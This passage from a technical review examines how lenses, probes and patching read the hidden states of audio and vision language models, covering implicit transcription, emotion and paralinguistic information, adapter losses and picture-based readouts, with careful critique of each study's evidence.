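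| Qwen2-Audio, adapter | 74.2 | 69.7 | 0.13 |
| SALMONN, Whisper encoder | 84.3 | 52.9 | 0.47 |
| SALMONN, adapter | 69.7 | 38.8 | 0.63 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, encoder | 30.8 | 12.3 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, adapter | 32.4 | 32.3 | 0.54 |

The adapters after Whisper lose some detail about sounds and words, but all three adapters make meaning easier to recover. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe identified nearly 70 per cent of the words from the vectors, while the tokens nearest to those vectors accounted for at most half.

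Training can also bring audio vectors closer to the vocabulary. *Bridging the Modality Gap* (2025) adds a module that ties these vectors to the language model's embedding table. With this module, the nearest tokens matched the transcript in meaning or pronunciation, while an ordinary adapter gave mostly irrelevant tokens. Some matches were Chinese characters, such as 菲 for a syllable that sounds like "fay", although all the training speech was English. Such characters match the sound of the speech, but their meanings are unrelated to the recording.

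### A transcript in the middle layers

In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models that both receive and produce speech. A separate module converts sound into numbered speech units, which the language model's vocabulary includes alongside text tokens. The training data switches between the two within a sentence. For example, a sentence might begin with the text "the monkey climbed", continue in speech units and end in text. The models learn only to predict the next text token or speech unit and are not trained to transcribe.

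Because the vocabulary contains both speech units and text tokens, a logit lens can show which kind dominates at each layer. In a model based on Llama 3.2 3B, speech units dominated up to layer 2, text tokens from there to about layer 25, and speech units again in the last layers. The pattern was the same among the 200 highest-ranked tokens alone, so the larger number of text tokens in the vocabulary doesn't explain it.

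To check whether the text matched the speech, Sternberg and colleagues compared the logit lens with a version of LatentLens and with trained probes. They counted a word as recovered if its first token was among the top ten candidates at any layer and any of the word's positions. The table gives the percentages of words recovered for the same model on 282 synthetic prompts and 2,100 natural recordings.

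| Method | Current word, synthetic | Current word, natural | Next word, synthetic | Next word, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9 | 71.7 | 23.9 | 27.1 |
| LatentLens | 68.1 | 40.3 | 41.2 | 20.0 |
| Probe | 87.7 | 89.4 | 30.6 | 57.4 |

The counting rule is generous, because a word that covers ten positions in a model with 28 layers has 280 chances to appear in a top ten. But other words of similar frequency, scored by the same rule, appeared much less often, so chance explains only a small part of the result. The three methods also use different lists of candidates. The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary, the probe ranks about 10,000 frequent tokens, and this version of LatentLens ranks a set of test words and distractors, each represented by its average hidden state in ordinary text. The table therefore can't be used to rank the methods, but it does show that all three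 find the spoken word.

The transcription often builds up as the word is spoken. The logit lens returned "why" before "white", "king" before "kingdom" and "pack" before "Pakistan". Sometimes its final readout was a similar-sounding word, such as "line" for "lime". A readout from the middle of a word can therefore match the sound so far but be unrelated to the word's meaning.

The strength of the effect depended on training. When Sternberg and colleagues trained their own versions of the Llama model, the logit lens recovered 49 per cent of current words if the model started from a trained language model and a third of its data was mixed speech and text. The figure was 4 per cent without mixed data and 2 per cent from a random start. It also fell to 3 per cent when five-sixths of the data was mixed.

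The readouts also include words nobody has spoken. After the prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" appeared in the middle layers. With the logit lens, the right answer appeared in this way for 41.6 per cent of the prompts. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) gives similar examples from a model that can listen and speak at the same time. As a user said "explain their pros and cons", the readout at "their" included "pro", and the readout at "and" included "cons". If the user had finished differently, a transcript made from these readouts would have contained a word the user never said.

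Among the models Sternberg and colleagues studied, those with more recoverable words were also better at choosing true spoken statements over false ones (rank correlation of 0.70). The team didn't intervene on the hidden states, so the transcription may be a by-product of good training rather than the reason for the better answers.

### Transcribing first, answering second

Many voice systems are cascades, in which one model transcribes the speech and a language model answers from the transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested whether single speech models work the same way internally. If they do, a speech model should give the same answers as a cascade with the same language model, including the same mistakes, on tasks where the transcript is sufficient.

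Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B, came close to behaving like its matching cascade. When sorting news stories by topic, the two agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 per cent of the time. They agreed less when judging sentiment (0.75) and answering commonsense questions (0.78). Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own cascade, with kappas between 0.54 and 0.85 on the three tasks.

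Billa then used the logit lens to look for the transcript. In Ultravox, almost none of the tokens decoded before layer 16 occurred in the transcript, but 34 per cent of those decoded at layer 31 did. In Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23 per cent at layer 28. These figures measure the share of decoded tokens that occur in the transcript, not the share of spoken words that the lens recovers. If someone says "stocks fell on Monday" and the readout is "stocks rose", half of the decoded tokens are in the transcript, but only a quarter of the spoken words have been recovered. The two models' figures are also hard to compare, because Billa read only the audio positions in Ultravox but all positions in Qwen2-Audio.

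Layer 31 is the last layer of Ultravox, so some of the tokens Billa counted may be predictions of the next word. For a recording that mentioned the House of Commons "on April 27th 1992", the readout was "the House of Commons in July", which looks more like a language model continuing a sentence than like a misheard date.

Billa tested how much of the message the readout preserved by giving the decoded text to a second copy of Llama and comparing its answers with Ultravox's. The table also shows agreement when the second copy received a Whisper transcript instead.

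| Task | Kappa with decoded text | Kappa with Whisper transcript |
|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Emotion | 0.15 | 0.56 |

A few keywords are enough to identify a story about football, but one missing "not" can reverse the sentiment of a review. Llama judged sentiment correctly from the decoded text 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance, while Ultravox itself was right 84 per cent of the time. The readout must therefore lose some of the information Ultravox has about the sentence.

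Billa's evidence that the models need their internal text is less clear. Erasing the directions that predict words reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task, while erasing random directions reduced it much less on the text-based tasks. But guessing would give about 50 per cent on the sentiment task, so a score near zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. The erasure also applied while the model was writing its answer, so it may have damaged the model's ability to produce any text.

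### Changing only the sound

A suitable word can also appear in a readout for reasons unrelated to the recording. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question is "music", a lens that returns common words may rank it highly for any clip. Jiajun Fan, Jingyuan Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, controlled for this by changing the audio while keeping the question and its four options the same. They used Qwen3-Omni and 140 clips from MMAU, a benchmark of questions about sounds, music and speech, and compared the right clip with a mismatched clip of the same category and with silence.

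They applied the logit lens at the audio positions and picked the option whose first token ranked highest at any position and layer in a given band. As with images in LLaVA, the audio comes before the question, so the printed options can't affect these positions. The table gives balanced accuracy, which corrects for some answer positions being more common than others. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

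| Layers | Right clip, per cent | Mismatched clip, per cent | Silence, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
| Middle (17–38 of 48) | 40.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| Late | 48.9 | 26.3 | 34.7 |

In the middle layers, the correct clip scored 18.2 points higher than silence, but silent inputs had fewer audio positions and so fewer chances of a good rank. The correct clip scored 7.8 points higher than mismatched clips, which had nearly as many positions, so this gap is a fairer estimate of what the particular recording contributed. It is statistically significant (p = 0.015) but modest.

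Jiajun Fan and colleagues conclude that the sound-driven signal separates most cleanly from other influences in the middle layers, because the result for silence falls to chance only there. The mismatched clips give less support for this. The right clip beat them by 9.2 points in the early layers and 22.6 in the late ones, so the middle layers don't stand out.

The median rank of the correct answer was 2,297 out of 152,064 tokens with the right clip, 5,040 with a mismatched clip, and 26,241 with silence. The sound moved the answer up the list, but someone reading only the top ten tokens would usually have missed it.

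In the team's examples, the relevant concept was also readable at only 4 to 30 per cent of the audio positions, such as 5 of 34 in a clip about the Kennedy assassination. Taking the best rank could pick up chance matches, so the team also searched ten clips for unrelated words such as "banana" and "umbrella". These made up 0.12 per cent of the readouts, compared with 1 to 34 per cent for the right concepts.

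Many of the words weren't English, although all the clips and questions were. Among top-ranked readouts that were real words, 52.6 per cent were English and 38.5 per cent Chinese. The Chinese word for music ranked first in 30 per cent of music clips and only 6 per cent of others, so the Chinese readouts reflect more than a general preference for common Chinese tokens. A list of English labels would therefore miss much of what this lens reads out.

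Other words named things that were not in the recording. For the sound of a skateboard, the readout changed across the layers from "rolling" to "skateboard" and then, briefly, to the Chinese for "skiing". Such words may reveal the model's associations, but they would be errors in a description of the sound.

To test whether the model used the audio positions, Jiajun Fan and colleagues took ten clips that it answered correctly with the sound and wrongly without it. They then used activation patching, copying hidden states at the audio positions from the run with sound into the run without it. Copying the early layers restored all ten answers, the middle layers nine, and the late layers none. Apparently, the information needed for the answer has already reached the text positions by the late layers. But a copied hidden state contains everything the model represents there, including anything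 the lens can't put into words. Huang and Wang's edits to pictures of flags were a stricter test of a readout, because they replaced only the part that chosen words could express.

The team's most striking example is a clip with the question of which president was forced to resign. The model's transcription was garbled, and its caption mentioned only presidents, senators and other politicians. But the logit lens ranked "water" and "gate" first at neighbouring audio positions, and "scandal", "president" and "Nixon" also ranked first. Jiajun Fan and colleagues interpret this as a hidden chain of reasoning from the Watergate scandal to Nixon.

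A simpler explanation is that the speaker said "Watergate", in which case the implicit transcription found by Sternberg and colleagues would produce "water" followed by "gate". Jiajun Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a failed transcription doesn't prove the words were never spoken, and an independent transcript of the clip would help settle whether they were. Fan and colleagues also selected the clip by hand, and it is the only one in which the readout at the audio positions produced the name that answers the question. In the Kennedy clip, the model's transcription already contained "assassination", and the answer, "Dallas", came from the printed options.

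### Beyond the words

Sound sources are the easiest non-verbal content to read out with a lens. In hand-picked clips, Jiajun Fan and colleagues found that the top-ranked word was "lions" for a roar, "rail" for a train and the Chinese word for "whip" for a whip. Like the objects in the image experiments, these are familiar things with ordinary names. A speaker's emotion is harder to read out, and the evidence for it depends on where researchers look.

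*AudioLens* (Chih-Kai Yang, Neo Ho and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to the end of a written prompt such as "The speaker's gender is", where the model is about to answer. It compared only the possible labels with one another, using 500 recordings for each attribute. The accuracy at the last layer was as follows:

| Attribute | Guessing, per cent | DeSTA2, per cent | Qwen-Audio, per cent | Qwen2-Audio, per cent |
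|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.0 | 85.0 | 67.5 | 86.2 |
| Spoken language | 12.5 | 91.5 | 88.7 | 90.5 |
| Emotion | 20.0 | 33.5 | 43.2 | 64.4 |
| Animal | 11.1 | 18.7 | 68.2 | 88.8 |

When Chih-Kai Yang and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the audio, accuracy usually fell sharply. The answer therefore depended on information that the last position took directly from the audio tokens, and the earlier text positions hadn't collected enough of it to make up for the loss.

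For recordings that the model got wrong, the right label often scored well in some middle layer and then declined. The team concludes that later layers degrade the information, but the way they grouped the recordings guarantees part of this pattern. A recording counts as wrong only if the right label loses at the last layer, so the score for that group must end at zero, whatever it was in earlier layers. Their follow-up experiment is better evidence. They took the hidden state from the layer where the animal recordings that DeSTA2 got wrong scored best and added it back five layers later, which improved accuracy by a relative 16.3 per cent. If accuracy started near the 18.7 per cent in the table, that is a gain of about three percentage points.

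The audio positions themselves seem to lose much of this content early. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Hao Yang, Minghan Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for age, gender and emotion on the averaged audio positions of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, both 28-layer models. Accuracy was high in layers 0 to 6, dropped at layer 7 and eventually approached chance. A probe for what the speaker wanted done, such as turning on a light, improved sharply at layer 7. Anyone applying a lens to the middle layers of these models would therefore be looking for the speaker's emotion after most of the easily accessible evidence had gone.

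Billa's probes on Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio show a smaller loss for simpler properties. The figures are $R^2$, the share of variation a linear prediction accounts for.

| Property | Model | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (roughly, loudness) | Ultravox | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Energy | Qwen2-Audio | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Pitch | Ultravox | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Pitch | Qwen2-Audio | 0.63 | 0.48 |

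The two results are compatible, since a model can preserve loudness and pitch without separating "child" from "adult" in a way a linear probe can use. The studies also tested different models. Neither loudness nor pitch has appeared as a word in the published readouts, so a probe is the only method here supported by evidence for these properties.

The models also rarely took a speaker's age into account. Hao Yang and colleagues wrote 70 questions that are safe for adults but risky for children, such as how to fix a broken lamp, and asked them in synthetic child voices. GPT-4.1 judged whether each response accounted for the child's age, for example by suggesting an adult's help. Qwen2.5-Omni did so for 5 of the 70 recordings and Kimi-Audio for 3. Fine-tuning layers 0 to 14 on other questions asked in contrasting voices raised these counts to 68 and 69. The audio encoder stayed frozen, so its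 output must already have distinguished the voices.

Jiajun Fan and colleagues report more success with words. They gave Qwen3-Omni each clip in two forms, as sound and as the model's own written caption, which omitted emotion by design. For the sound of a sarcastic voice, the readout included "frustration", though neither the prompt nor the caption contained the word. Of 39 emotional states that they read from sound, 33 were missing from the readouts of the captions. The captions' lack of emotion partly explains this gap, as does the use of clips where the two versions disagreed. The results show that some readouts of a voice go beyond its transcript, but they don't measure how often a lens would name the right emotion in an ordinary recording.

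*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports neurons in three audio models that represent the same attribute, such as emotion, speaker gender or spoken language, in both audio and text. Deactivating or steering these neurons changed the models' predictions. These findings give a reason to expect some overlap between audio representations and words. The degree of alignment varied, so an emotion may be easier to name in one model than in another.

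The clearest case of emotion without emotion words comes from a model whose readout is exact by design. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, built an adapter called C-Gate that can send the language model only mixtures of word embeddings. For each slice of speech $t$, it chooses a set $S_t$ of 16 tokens from the vocabulary and sends

$$\tilde e_t=\sum_{v\in S_t}\alpha_{t,v}\,E_v$$

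where the weights $\alpha_{t,v}$ are positive and add up to 1. Nobody has to search for the nearest words, because the 16 tokens and their weights are the whole input.

The combined system recognised the emotion in 84.3 per cent of 2,063 test recordings. But only 0.08 per cent of the slices had a word for an emotion, such as "angry" or "sadness", among their chosen tokens. The most frequent choices included "CSS", "foundation" and "repeat", which have no obvious connection with the speech. A probe that received only the counts of the chosen tokens still identified the emotion 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 23.7 per cent for always naming the most common emotion.

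The adapter and the language model had learned to use the vocabulary as a code, much like the false "Paris" and "London" descriptions that Šekrst and Geld imagined. A reader would learn almost nothing about the speaker's mood from the tokens' ordinary meanings. When Hsu and colleagues shuffled the embeddings that the adapter's token choices retrieved, accuracy at identifying emotion fell to 11.8 per cent. Setting all 16 weights equal lowered it only to 81.6 per cent, so most of the information lay in which tokens the adapter chose and in what order.

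One alternative is to name a feature from the sounds that activate it. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) apply sparse autoencoders to audio models, find representative clips for each learned feature and use an automatic captioning system to describe them. They check the names with human listeners and by steering the model. The names depend on what the captioning system can describe rather than on the nearest vocabulary token. They leave finer paralinguistic features to later work.

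## What does a text readout leave out?

C-Gate's tokens conveyed emotion almost entirely without emotion words. In other cases, content missing from a readout may also be missing from the vector, or a readout may include words for something the model never uses. These three cases are easy to confuse, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The information is absent | Even strong probes and attempts to reconstruct the original fail to recover it |
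| It is present but unnamed | A probe, or a direct comparison of vectors, recovers it when the words don't |
| It is named but unused | The right word ranks well, but the model answers as if it were missing |

### Below the top words

Much of the loss happens when a lens keeps only its highest-scoring words. Suppose a lens uses dot products to score two hidden states against the candidates "dog" at (1, 0), "grass" at (0, 1) and "lawn" at (0.8, 0.6).

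| Hidden state | dog | grass | lawn | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 4.8 | lawn |
| (8, 6) | 8 | 6 | 10 | lawn |

Both hidden states read out as "lawn", as would any vector in a range of directions 45 degrees wide. The other scores still distinguish them, since "grass" comes second for one and "dog" for the other. In this example, the scores for "dog" and "grass" are the two numbers that make up the hidden state.

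The same reasoning applies to a real model. If $\tilde h$ is the rescaled hidden state and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, the list of all scores is $s=W_U\tilde h$. With 152,064 tokens and hidden states of 3,584 numbers, that gives 152,064 equations for 3,584 unknowns. If the matrix has full rank, meaning that every change to the hidden state alters at least one score, the solution is unique:

$$\tilde h=(W_U^{\top}W_U)^{-1}W_U^{\top}s$$

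The complete list of scores therefore loses only what the rescaling removed, mainly the vector's length. Probabilities lose slightly more, because they stay the same when a constant is added to every score. One word from this vocabulary conveys at most about 17 bits, and an ordered list of five conveys at most about 86. The hidden state takes up 57,344 bits if each of its numbers is stored in 16 bits, although much of that precision may have little effect on the model's output.

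A person can't read through 152,064 scores, but a computer can use more of them than the top five. Veikherman and colleagues compared VELens, their rank-based method, with other ways to test LLaVA-1.6's image tokens for evidence of an object's colour, material or shape. The table gives the probability that each test scores a true attribute above a false one.

| What the test uses | Colour | Material | Shape |
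|---|---|---|---|
| The word's highest probability at any layer | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| The word's rank among its rivals, at every layer (VELens) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| The hidden states themselves, with a linear classifier | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Ranks can't contain more information than the hidden states they are computed from. They probably did better than the classifier because they present the evidence in a simpler form, so a small probe can learn from fewer examples. Their advantage over the highest probability may come partly from using every layer.

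### Content without a name

Looking further down the list doesn't help if no word describes what the picture shows. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues studied this problem with a matching task in *VLMs Need Words* (2026). The model sees a marked point in one picture and has to choose the matching point from four in a second picture. Some points have common names, such as a bicycle's pedal, but others don't, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. They sorted about 23,000 of these questions by whether the marked point had a name.

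They ran similar tests with familiar shapes and random squiggles, and with celebrities' faces and unfamiliar ones. For each question, they compared the model's answer with the option whose image tokens had hidden states most similar to those of the marked item. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in per cent, were as follows:

| Items to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Comparing hidden states |
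|---|---|---|---|
| Named points | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed points | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Known faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unfamiliar faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The unnamed items were harder even for the direct comparison, so difficulty explains some of the difference. But the model's better answer also fell further short of its hidden states when the items had no names. The shortfall was 13.7 percentage points for unnamed points, compared with 3.3 for named ones, and 29.0 for squiggles, compared with 0.1 for familiar shapes. For faces, the difference was small in this model. The shortfall was larger for unnamed items in 15 of the 16 main comparisons across models and tasks. The hidden-state figures come from whichever layer did best, which makes the shortfall look somewhat larger.

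Writing out its reasoning made Qwen3-VL-8B much worse at matching squiggles. Shahgir and colleagues found that when models had no name for a shape, they made up descriptions that misled them.

A logit lens has a similar problem. In Gemma 3 12B, one patch of a star decoded to unrelated words until about layer 30, then to words such as "triangle" and "pointed", and by layer 34 to "star". A patch of a squiggle decoded to "legs". To measure how well such readouts distinguish two items, the team collected the top word for every patch of each and calculated

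$$D(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of words. If a star gives "star", "pointed" and "yellow", and a circle gives "circle", "round" and "yellow", they share one word out of five and the distance is 0.8. If two squiggles both give "legs" and "line", the distance is 0, even if their hidden states differ enough to tell them apart. In both models that the team examined this way, familiar shapes and known faces had larger average distances than squiggles and unfamiliar faces from layer 4 onwards.

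The team then taught two smaller models names for the squiggles. The training included no comparisons of shapes across two pictures, but it improved the models' matching. Qwen3-VL-2B's matching score rose from 29.0 per cent to 86.0 with the names of ordinary objects, 70.2 with human names and 62.8 with random strings of six characters. Gemma 3 4B improved less, and its largest gain came with the random strings. A model that has learned to call a certain squiggle "brick" can use the word to find its match, but someone who reads "brick" from the hidden state learns nothing about the squiggle's outline.

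Learning names wasn't necessary for matching shapes, though. When Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B directly on 1,000 matching problems with squiggles, it scored 98.7 per cent on new squiggles. It had never seen mazes in training, but it scored 99.4 per cent on simple ones and 62.8 per cent on the most complex. Its readouts distinguished the shapes less well than those of the model that had learned ordinary names, yet it matched the shapes more accurately. A model can therefore use visual detail that the top words in its readout barely reflect.

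Arrangement is also hard to express as a list of words. If three patches read "apple", the picture may show three apples or one large one. Veikherman and colleagues point out that detecting a cat and a dog separately doesn't establish which is on the left, and they exclude counting and spatial relations from the scope of their method. A map of readouts shows only roughly where things are, because each patch in LLaVA-1.5 is 14 pixels wide and may hold information from elsewhere in the image. Shape can be hard to read out even when there is a word for it, because no patch in the middle of a table shows whether the top is round or square.

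### What the adapter changes

No lens applied after the adapter can recover information that the adapter discards. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. In one test, they found each image's nearest neighbours before and after the adapter and calculated the overlap, which is the percentage of neighbours that stayed the same.

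On photographs of 200 bird species, they also checked how often at least one of the five nearest images showed the same species.

| Model | Neighbours kept, per cent | Same species found before adapter, per cent | Same species found after adapter, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40 | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| Idefics2 | 39 | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 11.7 | 26.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL kept the fewest neighbours, but its images became more than twice as good at finding their own species. New neighbours therefore don't necessarily mean lost information, since an adapter can also rearrange images in a more useful way. In the other two models the adapter did make species harder to find by distance. (The text of the paper gives LLaVA's decline as 41.4 per cent, but the figures in its table imply about 21 per cent.)

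A more direct test is to reconstruct the image encoder's vectors from the adapter's output, which Li and colleagues did by training a network for each model. The average error on COCO photographs was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. The team had standardised the vectors, so always guessing the average would score about 1 if these are errors per number, as their size suggests. By that measure, LLaVA's adapter preserves nearly everything, which is plausible because its output has four times as many numbers as its input.

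The high errors for the other two models are weak evidence that their adapters lose information. Their adapters do compress the image into fewer numbers, but their reconstruction networks were also transformers, while LLaVA's was a simple three-layer network. When Li and colleagues tried a transformer on LLaVA, the error on one set of photographs was 0.237, compared with 0.050 for the simple network. Both networks received the same adapter output, so the extra error must have come from the transformer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate information lost in the adapter from the limits of the reconstruction network.

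They also checked whether reconstruction errors affect answers, using photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, with the part relevant to each question marked. LLaVA's answers tended to be less accurate when the error in the relevant part was larger, but not when the error elsewhere was larger. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship between error and accuracy. In one picture of a row of numbers, LLaVA got the fifth number wrong, and some of the patches showing that number were among the ten hardest to reconstruct. But small or blurred print could be hard both to reconstruct and to read, so the adapter may not be the cause.

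### Evidence the model doesn't use

When a model gives a wrong answer about a picture, the evidence for the right one may be missing from its hidden states, or the model may have failed to use it. Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often each happens in LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. They asked multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of an object, such as a traffic light. They counted an error as a failure to use evidence if their probes detected both the object and its correct attribute in the image tokens.

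The best test for locating the object measured attention from the question's word for the object to the correct part of the picture, rather than using a word readout. It distinguished the object's region from the rest almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 for LLaVA and 0.96 for Qwen. The ranks of the object's name scored 0.90 and 0.81, respectively.

The probes found the necessary evidence in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, the team also calculated lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 per cent. The reasoning for LLaVA goes as follows:

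1. The probes found too little evidence in 15.6 per cent of the errors. Some of these are cases where the evidence is truly absent, and others are cases where the probes missed it.
2. To see how the probes behave when evidence is weak, the team added noise to the object in each picture. The published bound implies that the probes then found too little evidence about 69 per cent of the time.
3. The team assumes that the probes would come up empty at least this often if the evidence were truly absent.
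4. If $a$ is the share of errors where it is absent, then $0.69a$ can be at most 0.156, so $a$ is at most about 22.5 per cent. The evidence must be present in the other 77.5 per cent.

The third step is the weak point. A probe might find "yellow" in the image tokens for a banana because those tokens resemble the word "banana", which often occurs with "yellow", even if they carry no information about the colour itself. The probes also test only for the right answer, so they can't distinguish a model that ignored clear evidence from one that had to choose between conflicting evidence, such as when the same patches support both "red" and "green".

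Some of the errors may also be debatable. The team grouped the dataset's many detailed colour labels into 11 colours, putting "cream colored" under white but "off white" under grey. A model that calls an off-white wall white would therefore count as wrong. LLaVA's overall error rate was 39.2 per cent, so there may be a fair number of such cases.

An intervention gives some independent support. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text to the object's region, multiplying its weight by about 7.4 before the usual rescaling. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12 per cent of the other errors, but it made just under 5 per cent of the correct answers wrong. So the probes help predict which errors more attention can fix. But about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so too little attention to the object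 can't be the whole explanation.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that models did worse on written problems shown as images mainly because they skipped step-by-step reasoning, not because they misread the text.

### Reading at the wrong position

A lens can also miss information that sits in a different token. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares models such as LLaVA with Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch to both understand and produce images. In all of them, a special token marks where the image ends and the text begins.

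The team blocked attention from the text either to this end-of-image token or to all the image tokens before it. The table gives the models' scores for answering questions and writing captions.

| Model | Task | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
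| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In LLaVA, image information passes directly from the image tokens to the text tokens. In Chameleon, most of it first collects in the end-of-image token and passes to the text tokens from there. Emu3 is between the two, since blocking the image tokens hurt its answers to questions more than blocking the end-of-image token did.

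Serra and colleagues tested what each token contained by counting how many of its 30 nearest neighbours in other pictures showed the same class of object. In Chameleon and Emu3, the ordinary image tokens gradually lost information about the object's class after about layer 10, while the end-of-image token kept it. A patch-by-patch readout of Chameleon's later layers could therefore look empty even though the model still had the information it needed. In LLaVA, the image tokens kept the information throughout.

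Attention alone wouldn't have shown a researcher which token held information about the object's class. In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last token of the image itself received 66 to 86 per cent of the text's attention to the image but contained almost no information about the class. LLaVA-1.5's sink tokens also attract attention without describing the picture.

Activation patching confirmed the role of the end-of-image token. When the team replaced the token's activations with those from a picture of another animal, Chameleon favoured the new animal in about 90 per cent of cases and Emu3 in about 75 per cent. The same replacement had no effect on LLaVA.

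Serra and colleagues suspect that several features of these models cause the bottleneck, including training from scratch, learning to generate images, and an encoder that captures local visual detail rather than meaning. However, when they fine-tuned a model with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, other tokens took over its function, and the model performed almost normally with that token blocked. The best place to apply a lens can therefore change with further training, even if the architecture stays the same.

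### Reading a hidden state as a picture

If words are the limitation, a model that can draw offers another kind of readout. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, developed a picture readout for six models that handle both text and images. It reads the hidden states of text tokens, not image tokens:

1. Take the hidden state $h$ of one word at layer $\ell$.
2. Adjust it to the usual range of values at a fixed layer $R$, where the model can draw well from such states.
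3. Put the result in place of the word "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", at layer $R$.
4. Let the model's own image generator produce the picture.

The adjustment in the second step is

$$v=\mu_R+s_R\frac{Dx}{\|Dx\|},\qquad x=h-\mu_\ell$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_R$ are the average hidden states at the two layers, $D$ rescales each number to its usual spread at layer $R$, and $s_R$ is the typical distance from the average there. These values come from ordinary text, so the method needs no training on pictures.

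In one test, the models had to answer questions such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on. The question never mentions an elephant, but the hidden state at "animal" can produce a picture of one. Braun and colleagues compared the pictures with the logit lens, the tuned lens and, for three of the models, the Jacobian lens. A picture counted as a success if at least two of three AI judges recognised the object in at least two of three attempts. A text lens counted as a success if the object was among its top ten tokens. The table shows how many questions each method succeeded on.

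| Model | Questions | Picture, at the description | Best text lens, at the description | Picture, at a later token | Best text lens, at a later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 15 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Show-o2 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

At the end of the description ("animal" in the example), the pictures revealed far more than the words. This comparison favours the pictures because it uses layer $R$, which the team had chosen for drawing. Further along, where the results are for the best token and layer, the text lenses matched or beat the pictures in three of the four models. The two kinds of readout work at different places, so if one fails, it is worth trying the other.

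Context also affected the pictures. In sentences that used a word in two senses, such as "seal" for both the animal and the wax, the six models drew both meanings correctly for 11.5 to 15 of 20 words, averaged over two orders. In another example, Show-o2 was told to copy a sentence while thinking about a bicycle. The hidden state at the word "the" in its copy produced a picture of a bicycle in all three attempts. It never did so when the instruction mentioned a rose instead or was missing.

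The method was much worse with pronouns. In "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", the picture for "it" should show a sandwich. If "ate" is changed to "lit", the picture should show a candle. Out of 20 such pairs of texts, BAGEL and HunyuanImage-3.0 got both pictures right for none, SenseNova-U1 for 4 and Show-o2 for 16. On a larger set of similar texts, BAGEL named the right object 78 per cent of the time when asked, but got both pictures right for only 2 per cent of the pairs. BAGEL must have been able to work out what "it" meant, even though the picture readout couldn't show this.

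Training can improve the pictures produced from a model's hidden states without improving its written answers. When Braun and colleagues trained BAGEL so that the hidden state of "it" produced a picture of the right object, the success rate for pairs rose from 2 to 86 per cent, but the model's accuracy at naming the object fell from 78 to 74 per cent. In some other tests, similar training did improve written answers. For example, Show-o2 became better at saying whether bread from a toaster was white or brown.

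Combinations of properties were also difficult. After the models read that a car was red, none of their hidden states for a later "it" produced pictures with both the right object and the right colour. When the team inserted the hidden states of both "red" and "it", Show-o2 succeeded for five of eight new pairs. The layer mattered too. Using the hidden state from just before its answer, Show-o2 drew the unnamed object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27.

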